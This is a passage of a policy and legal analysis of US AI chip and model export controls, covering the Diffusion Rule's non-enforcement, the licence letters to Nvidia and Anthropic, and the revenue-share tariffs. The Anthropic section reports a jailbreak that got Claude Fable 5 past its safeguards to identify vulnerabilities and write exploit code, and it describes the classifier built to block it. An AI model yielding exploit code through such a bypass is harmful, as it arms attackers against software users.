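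Commerce issued three pieces of guidance on China with the announcement. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. Another was to set out the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models, and a third was to help companies keep smuggling out of their supply chains. Kharon concluded that the administration was focusing its controls more narrowly on China, not abandoning them.

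The replacement took much longer. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the government said that BIS would rescind "portions" of the rule and write a more streamlined one. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS withdrew it fifteen days later, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported that the withdrawn draft covered chip exports to every country, which suggests that officials had come close to restoring the Biden rule's reach.

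BIS repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. The rule had been law for 675 days, but BIS never enforced its new requirements.

### What the unenforced text meant for companies

In 2025 and early 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement, country quotas and a control on model weights. A company had to know about the press release to learn that BIS was applying none of them. The press release also did not specify which older controls remained, even though the Diffusion Rule had mixed old and new requirements.

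The most serious confusion concerned Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company was, including, for example, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule deleted this separate requirement and folded it into a new paragraph that required a licence for everyone. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirements, exporters could not tell whether the older one still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

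BIS answered the question on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. BIS was therefore enforcing the paragraph for buyers with parent companies in China and ignoring it for other buyers, a distinction the paragraph does not make. The guidance also told companies where to find the procedure for reporting their own violations. Non-enforcement was meant to relieve exporters, but it left exporters who had misread it open to penalties.

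### GAO's decision of May 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce should have sent its announcement to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and it defines a rule as any agency statement that applies to the future and puts law or policy into effect, with three exceptions.

GAO first separated the planned repeal from the decision not to enforce the rule. It found that it was too early to review the repeal, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO had reasoned in a similar way about draft guidance from NIST in 2024, which NIST intended to revise after public comment.

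The non-enforcement policy was different, and GAO reached its conclusion in five steps:

1. An agency had made the statement. ECRA gives power over exports to the president, but Commerce was using authority that the statute assigns to it, not just passing on a presidential decision.
2. The statement applied to every company subject to the rule, and to future conduct.
3. It changed policy, because Commerce had refused to enforce the whole rule and had presented this as a break with the previous administration.
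4. It was final. Commerce had not issued it as a draft, asked for comments or named any later step that might change it.
5. No exception applied. The announcement did not concern one named company or the agency's own personnel. It did concern agency practice, but it had a substantial effect on outsiders, because it suspended their duties to obtain licences and report, along with their right to use the new exceptions.

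The announcement was therefore a rule, and Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

Commerce had argued that the press release was not final, relying on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. Under that decision, an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when someone can sue, not when Congress can review a rule.

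Commerce also argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited earlier GAO decisions on the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally, and on the end of a programme that returned migrants to Mexico while they waited for hearings. GAO had found that neither policy needed to go to Congress, because immigration law still determined the migrants' rights and duties. But GAO thought the chip announcement was closer to a January 2026 case in which the credit union regulator used a press statement to end a duty to report income from overdraft fees. Commerce had weakened its position by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

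The fifth step is the most open to challenge. GAO found that the announcement changed companies' rights and duties, but it also accepted that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. A stricter reading would be that only the chance of a penalty had changed, not the duties. But an agency could then avoid congressional review by announcing that it would ignore a rule instead of repealing it. GAO's approach prevents this, but it does not cover an agency that stops enforcing a rule without announcing it, because there is no statement to review.

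### What followed the decision

The Senate printed the decision in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. By Senate practice, printing such a GAO finding starts the period in which senators can use a special procedure to force a vote on disapproving the rule. A disapproval would still have needed a majority in both houses, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Even a successful disapproval would only have cancelled the announcement and would not have made BIS investigate anyone.

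GAO cannot make an agency comply, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing an agency's omissions under the Act. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". BIS guidance of 31 May, less than three weeks after the decision, still described the non-enforcement policy as current, and the policy continued until the repeal.

### Why export rules change so quickly

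The Diffusion Rule was as easy to create as to abandon. Because ECRA exempts export controls from the comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act, BIS could issue the rule without proposing it first. The same exemption let it make the replacement public on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later, with comments due the following January. In autumn 2025, BIS suspended another export rule for a year, 41 days after publishing it (Federal Register, 2025).

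BIS could therefore have repealed the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 by publishing a short notice. GAO mentioned the usual notice-and-comment procedure when it listed Commerce's remaining steps, but ECRA did not require that procedure. The eighteen-month delay was probably due more to the difficulty of agreeing on a replacement, as the withdrawn draft of March 2026 also suggests. Meanwhile, the administration got most of what it wanted from a repeal by not enforcing the rule.

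Officials have less freedom when the Administrative Procedure Act applies in full. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) by memorandum, without any public procedure. The programme protected some people from deportation if they had come to the United States as children, and let them work. In September 2017, when about 700,000 people depended on DACA, the first Trump administration tried to end it with another memorandum. Lower courts kept most of it running, and in June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the government in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*.

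The Court accepted that the department could end DACA, but found its decision to do so "arbitrary and capricious", which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids. The official responsible had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the permission to work, or weighed the interests of people who had planned their lives around the programme. The department could try again with better reasons, but the programme outlasted the administration that had tried to end it.

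A similar challenge to the chip announcement would have faced two obstacles. ECRA excludes judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so no court could have asked whether Commerce had considered a partial repeal or the interests of companies that had already prepared for the rule. Courts also rarely review a decision not to enforce the law. The Supreme Court could review the end of DACA because that programme went beyond non-enforcement by taking applications and giving people benefits. Commerce's announcement only told staff not to apply a rule. A company could still have argued that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA, but the announcement had lifted a burden from most of the companies best placed to sue.

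### What the November 2026 rule removed, kept and added

The repeal was part of a new interim final rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule removed the control on model weights and several of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions. It also narrowed the worldwide licence requirement, on which the country quotas had depended, to the countries that had needed licences before 2025.

BIS kept two provisions that made existing controls work better: the exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips, and worldwide American jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Jurisdiction does not by itself require a licence, but it lets BIS require one for a chip made in Taiwan and sold to Brazil, for example, even if the chip never passes through the United States.

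The rule then added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which had all been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Sales to companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports them, so an American cloud provider can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. The Diffusion Rule had also favoured American companies, but it had limited the share of their computing power they could place abroad.

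The other main addition covered remote access. A Chinese company can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in another country instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would bring the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that share work as a single system are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between them. The requirement can also apply after the sale, if an operator later begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that already did so had 90 days to obtain a licence.

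The limit equals about 758 H100s, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier buyer import each year without a licence. At 40 percent of their full speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The Diffusion Rule had restricted remote access mainly for training frontier models and had expressly allowed customers to rent chips to run existing ones. The 2026 limit is based on the amount of computing power rather than its purpose, with an exception for some commercial recommendation systems. In this respect, the new rule is stricter for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but it is much looser for buyers in most of the former middle tier.

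BIS removed entry 4E091, the only licence requirement written specifically for the weights of AI models. The entry was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, when Commerce decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models, but officials sent the company a letter instead of resuming enforcement of the entry.

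## Licence letters to single companies: Nvidia's H20 chip and Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department can control a product by sending an is-informed letter to a single company, without writing a rule. It used this power on Nvidia in April 2025, on the makers of chip-design software in May 2025 and on Anthropic in June 2026. It relaxed or withdrew each of these controls within four months.

### How a letter takes effect and how it ends

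ECRA lets Commerce impose a licence requirement either by changing its regulations or by notifying people individually. To give individual notice under the regulations, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that an item will contribute to certain uses or reach someone involved in them. These uses include nuclear weapons, missiles, Chinese supercomputers and foreign military intelligence.

A senior BIS official normally gives the notice, which can be oral if a written version follows within two working days. The company must comply as soon as it receives the notice. After that, a shipment without a licence carries the same civil and criminal penalties as a breach of a published rule.

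ECRA already exempts export rules from the usual public comment procedure, so the letters save less time than *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests when it describes them as a way to avoid the delay of public comment. But to issue a rule, BIS still has to draft terms for a whole industry, clear them with other departments and publish them, none of which is required for a letter. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Congressional Review Act also exempts rules that apply to one named company, so Commerce does not have to send the letter to Congress.

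Commerce can end the requirement by sending another letter. It can also keep the requirement and grant licences under it, or exempt particular customers.

A company that objects can apply for a licence or, within 45 days, appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. The requirement stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it, and the under secretary's decision is final. In court, the company can argue only that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA.

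### A chip built to fit the 2023 limits

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023. The new limits depended on TPP and on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed no licence for China if its density was below 3.2. The H20 performs about 296 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. An H100 has nearly seven times the TPP.

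The 2023 limits did not cover how fast a chip reads from its memory. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for a standard H100. A chip running a finished language model has to read the model's weights repeatedly, and this often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 was therefore good for running frontier models, though weak for training them. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

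On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters or parents there. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, shows that the requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Commerce closed the gap in its 2023 limits for one company without changing the limits. AMD's MI308 chip came under a similar requirement.

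The government told Nvidia that the H20 chips might go into a supercomputer in China. On 14 April it added that the licence requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

### What the requirement cost Nvidia

Nvidia had a large stock of H20s and had committed itself to buying more parts. On its May 2025 earnings call, Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company complained that it had sold the chip with the previous administration's approval and now had no grace period in which to sell its remaining stock. Its filings over the following year give these figures:

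| Item | Amount | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Expected charge for stock and purchase commitments | Up to $5.5 billion | April 2025 |
| Actual charge | $4.5 billion | May 2025 |
| H20 sales that quarter, before the requirement | $4.6 billion | May 2025 |
| H20 sales it could not complete that quarter | $2.5 billion | May 2025 |
| Expected loss of H20 sales in the next quarter | About $8 billion | May 2025 |
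| H20 sales under licences granted from August 2025 | About $60 million | Early 2026 |

The charge covers chips and parts that Nvidia had paid for or promised to buy, while the lost sales are revenue it never received. Nvidia (2025) calculated that its adjusted gross margin for the quarter would have been 71.3 percent without the charge, instead of 61 percent. The company could absorb the loss, since its total revenue still rose 69 percent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

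Some of the written-down stock turned out to have value. Nvidia had told investors in May that the H20 had no market outside China. In August, Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million in H20 sales outside China for the quarter that had just ended, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge. It sold no H20s to customers based in China in that quarter.

### A security risk in April, a bargaining tool in July

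On 14 July, 96 days after the requirement began, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant it licences. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days earlier. On 15 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the change on television. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* quotes him as calling the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where American and Chinese officials had held trade talks in May and June.

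A month earlier, Bessent had described the same control differently to Congress. He denied that the agreement with China was a quid pro quo. When members asked whether the administration planned to ease China's access to advanced chips, he cited the H20 restriction as proof that it had tightened access.

The bargaining account does not prove that the April reason was false, because a government can believe that a chip is dangerous and still allow its sale in exchange for something it values more. But in July officials also played down the danger. Bessent said that the government would approve sales if it judged that Huawei or another Chinese manufacturer already had an equivalent chip, and he suggested that this was the case. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 "heavily deprecated". These arguments are hard to reconcile with a restriction for the indefinite future, because Huawei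 was already selling its Ascend AI chips in April and the H20 was only three months newer then. The trade talks explain the timing better than any change in the chip or its competitors.

The reversal also divided Republicans. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had strongly supported the April restriction. He said that the H20 had contributed significantly to the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, and asked the Commerce Department for an explanation.

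Commerce began issuing licences in early August, about four months after the requirement took effect, according to Reuters' *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China*. An official confirmed this two days after Huang met Trump again. Reuters could not establish how many licences Commerce had issued, which customers they covered or what the shipments were worth. By then, the administration expected 15 percent of the revenue in return for the licences.

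The licences brought Nvidia little revenue. At the end of August, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the coming quarter if geopolitical problems eased (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). Sales under the August licences came to about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report for the year to January 2026. China had meanwhile discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

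### The chip-design software letters

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for electronic design automation software. Engineers use this software to design and check chips before manufacture. The letters required the companies to get licences to supply Chinese customers, who could not easily replace the software.

BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, less than six weeks after the first letter, and the software companies restored their customers' access. After the London talks, the United States had announced that it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths. Nvidia, by contrast, still needed a licence for each H20 sale because Commerce had kept the requirement for that chip.

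### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

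Commerce's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any foreign national, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's staff. US citizens and permanent residents did not count as foreign nationals. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

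The licence requirement applied to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide, including for Americans.

#### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

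Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said that the jailbreak made it possible to operate a cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

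Anthropic later published a test of its claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the control did not deprive foreign attackers of this ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

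The government's better argument is that a different jailbreak, one that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards, would have given the public abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely, because both products used the same model. Testers had not found such a method, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. This risk could justify some precautions before a public release. It is less clear why it justified immediately recalling a model that, according to a person close to the company, officials had tested and approved for release only days before.

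#### Partial release and withdrawal

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted the listed organisations that could use Mythos 5, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three undertakings that Anthropic had given:

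- to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter included no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

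For its side of the settlement, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and a substantial amount of computing power for testing and research. These promises went far beyond fixing one jailbreak, and the June executive order on voluntary testing had not required them.

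### Was use of a model an export?

The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of ECRA lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce send an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

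The letter depended on treating access to a running model as an export, because Fable 5's users never received the model's weights. They sent requests over the internet to computers that Anthropic controlled and got answers back. The AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights would therefore not have let Commerce cut them off.

The regulations make it difficult to treat use of a hosted model as an export. A company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not such a release, because the user sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology did not count as a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI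 Models* (2026) adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter.

The House also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled items. The bill's passage is consistent with BIS's own earlier reading, but it does not settle the question, because a bill can clarify a power that already exists.

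Commerce could reply that an AI model is unlike ordinary software because access to it can transfer some of the underlying technology even if the weights never move. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that distillation is laborious, like reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that reconstruction, but the regulations still do not treat giving a foreign national the version that runs as a deemed export.

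Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might meet this definition, which would support a control on answers of that kind. It is a weak basis for controlling both models entirely, because most of their answers have nothing to do with hacking and the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models would help to make.

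Two further objections concerned the letter's geographic scope and Commerce's procedure. The military-intelligence provision covers particular countries, but the letter applied to a Canadian programmer as much as to a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on that basis. ECRA also calls for several departments to identify an emerging technology together, with public notice, before Commerce controls it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

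Commerce had a stronger legal case for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them worked directly with the model weights, and giving someone access to weights probably is a release of technology. Yet Commerce dropped this part of the control early, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement on 26 June. Officials may have realised that the restriction kept some of the company's specialists away from the model they needed to repair, a problem Rozenshtein had pointed out on 15 June.

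### Commerce's defence to Congress

Kessler defended the letter at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before Commerce acted. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said such work was the responsibility of CAISI, Commerce's testing centre for AI models.

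CAISI's findings do not obviously support the recall. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government may have had classified evidence about the underlying model that supported the recall, but Commerce has not published an assessment that would let outsiders judge.

Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. He was in effect using the threat of an export letter to enforce a voluntary framework. OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners in June at the government's request, apparently without a letter.

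Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

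### Speed, secrecy and the right to object

| | Nvidia's H20 | Chip-design software | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement began | 9 April 2025 | Late May 2025 | 12 June 2026 |
| First relief | Early August 2025 | 2 July 2025 | 26 June 2026 |
| Time to first relief | About four months | Under six weeks | Two weeks |
| How relief came | Individual licences | Full withdrawal | Exemptions, then full withdrawal |
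| What the government sought | Trade concessions, later a share of revenue | Trade concessions | Security undertakings |

Commerce could impose each control within a day but took different lengths of time to relax them, probably because the controls hurt different groups. The H20 requirement hurt Nvidia and its Chinese customers, and it gave American negotiators something to trade. The Anthropic letter took a widely used product away from American companies, including some that defended critical infrastructure. Rozenshtein observed at the time that a long ban could also damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

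Commerce published none of the letters when it sent them. The public learned about the H20 requirement six days later because Nvidia told its investors. Anthropic announced the June order the same evening, and journalists obtained the full text within four days. Both companies had strong reasons to speak, since Nvidia faced a multibillion-dollar charge and Anthropic had to explain why its product was no longer available. A smaller company with less at stake might have said nothing, and its competitors would not have known about the control.

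Even with the letter's text, other developers could not tell which abilities would bring them a similar letter. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead use a temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet classified. BIS could add a technology to that category quickly, but it would have to publish a description that applied to every developer.

The right to appeal was of little use to either company. Nvidia would have had to ask BIS to overturn its own decision while Trump's negotiators were using that decision in trade talks. Anthropic's appeal would have gone to Kessler, who would have had to overrule his superior, Lutnick. Instead, Nvidia sought meetings with the president and Anthropic sent technical staff to Commerce almost every day. Both companies got results faster than they probably would have in court.

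Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA.

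Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer applies, although they can still hear it if the government is free to repeat the order. Lutnick's express right to reimpose the control gives Legion an argument for continuing. But the government can generally make such a case much harder by withdrawing a letter before a judge rules, and it can send a similar letter later.

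Anthropic had more success in court against the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in February 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At a hearing in July she had said that the government's position seemed to conflict with the First Amendment. Anthropic could have made a similar First Amendment claim against the export letter, but it would have had to show that Commerce was punishing it for its views, and a judge would have been reluctant to second-guess the security reason Lutnick had given. Lin had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation earlier, but her August ruling came six months after it was made, while the export letter was in force for only eighteen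 days.

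## Export licences exchanged for payments and trade concessions

In August 2025 the Commerce Department began to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell restricted chips to China again if they gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the administration adopted a 25 percent tariff on sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The administration also suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a trade truce with China.

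### The 15 percent arrangement

President Trump told reporters on 11 August 2025 that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent in return for approving the sales, and had settled for 15. AMD accepted the same share for its MI308 chip.

The government never published the terms. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had issued no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under the licences, according to its filing for the quarter, which Capital Brief quotes. Without a regulation, outsiders could not tell when payments were due, which government account would receive them, or whether Commerce could cancel a company's licence for refusing to pay.

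It is unclear whether either company paid. A 15 percent share of Nvidia's roughly $60 million in sales under the August licences would have been about $9 million. Nvidia's annual report gives the revenue but mentions no payment in its account of those licences. According to Fortune, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was by then presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

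### Licence fees and export taxes

ECRA, the statute under which the licences are issued, forbids any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The administration could answer that a share of later sales is not a fee for handling an application, since a company that received a licence and sold nothing would owe nothing. But that reading would let officials charge any amount, provided they collected it after approval. Trump had also described the payment as his condition for approving the sales, which ties it closely to the consideration of the application.

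The Constitution separately bans taxes and duties on goods exported from any state, and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods, even though Congress had not aimed the tax at exports. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously rejected a harbour charge on exporters because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than on how much the exporter used the harbour, and so was not the fee for services that the government claimed. A percentage of chip revenue has the same weakness, because processing a licence for $1 billion of chips does not cost Commerce a hundred times as much as processing one for $10 million.

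The government could call the payment a voluntary term of a contract, but a company that cannot ship without paying has little choice. The government's better argument is that the Constitution's ban on export taxes may not have covered many of the H20 sales. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai never leaves an American state. That argument would not have helped with ECRA's ban on fees, which covers licence applications wherever the goods ship from. Congress, which alone has the power to tax, also had not authorised a charge on these sales.

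### Why few parties could sue

To bring a case in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that a judge can remedy. Nvidia and AMD could have shown such an injury if they had paid, but if they had won, they might have lost their licences as a result. Commerce could have started refusing applications again, and ECRA leaves little room to challenge a refusal in court.

Others would have struggled to show an injury. A company with no restricted chips to sell in China had lost nothing. Taxpayers generally cannot sue over the management of public money, and individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over a president's failure to follow a statute. Nvidia's shareholders might have sued its directors for making an unlawful payment, but $9 million was tiny compared with the company's $215.9 billion in revenue that year. Nvidia still warned investors that a government request for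 a percentage of revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay.

A refund claim was probably the most practical way to challenge the charge. American coal producers pursued such claims after a court struck down a tax on exported coal in 1998. A chip company could likewise have paid, waited until it no longer needed the government's goodwill, and then asked for its money back. Meanwhile, the government could have kept collecting without a ruling on whether the charge was legal.

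### H200 sales for a 25 percent share

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," he wrote in a social media post quoted by ArcaMax. The decision followed a meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

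Eight months before Trump offered China the H200, the government had restricted the H20 because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H200 is far better suited to that use, with a TPP of about 15,800, which matches the H100's and is far above the H20's.

The licensing rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2026 covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To have an application reviewed case by case, the exporter had to certify that:

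- the sale would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American users;
- the total computing power it sent to China and Macau in a given product would not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers in the same product;
- no military, intelligence or weapons programme would receive the chips or use them over the internet;
- the buyer would screen its own cloud customers and disclose intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places;
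- a cloud provider would not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users missing from the licence unless BIS agreed;
- an independent American laboratory would test a sample from every shipment, inside the United States, before it left.

The volume limit was looser than it appeared. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The count began when the chip first went on sale, so past American sales still allowed exports to China after American buyers had moved to newer chips. Several other conditions depended on what Chinese buyers told the exporter about their own customers. BIS gave itself the right to check, but American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

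The rule also treated the same Chinese company differently depending on where its data centre was. BIS would consider an application to send H200s to Shanghai on its merits, but an application for the company's site in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

### The tariff that collects the money

BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States. It continued to presume denial for chips shipped to China from other countries, so TSMC could not send licensed H200s directly from Taiwan. The chips had to enter the United States first, where the laboratory would test them and customs officers could charge a duty.

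Trump created that duty on 14 January, the day before the licensing rule took effect. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the tariff and the licensing rule use the same performance thresholds.

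The proclamation exempted chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups, consumer products, civil industry and government. In effect, the tariff applied to chips "not intended for use in the United States" (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they later re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation ruled this out. Nvidia told investors that the tariff would apply to every H200 it shipped under the programme, because its licence required an inspection in the United States.

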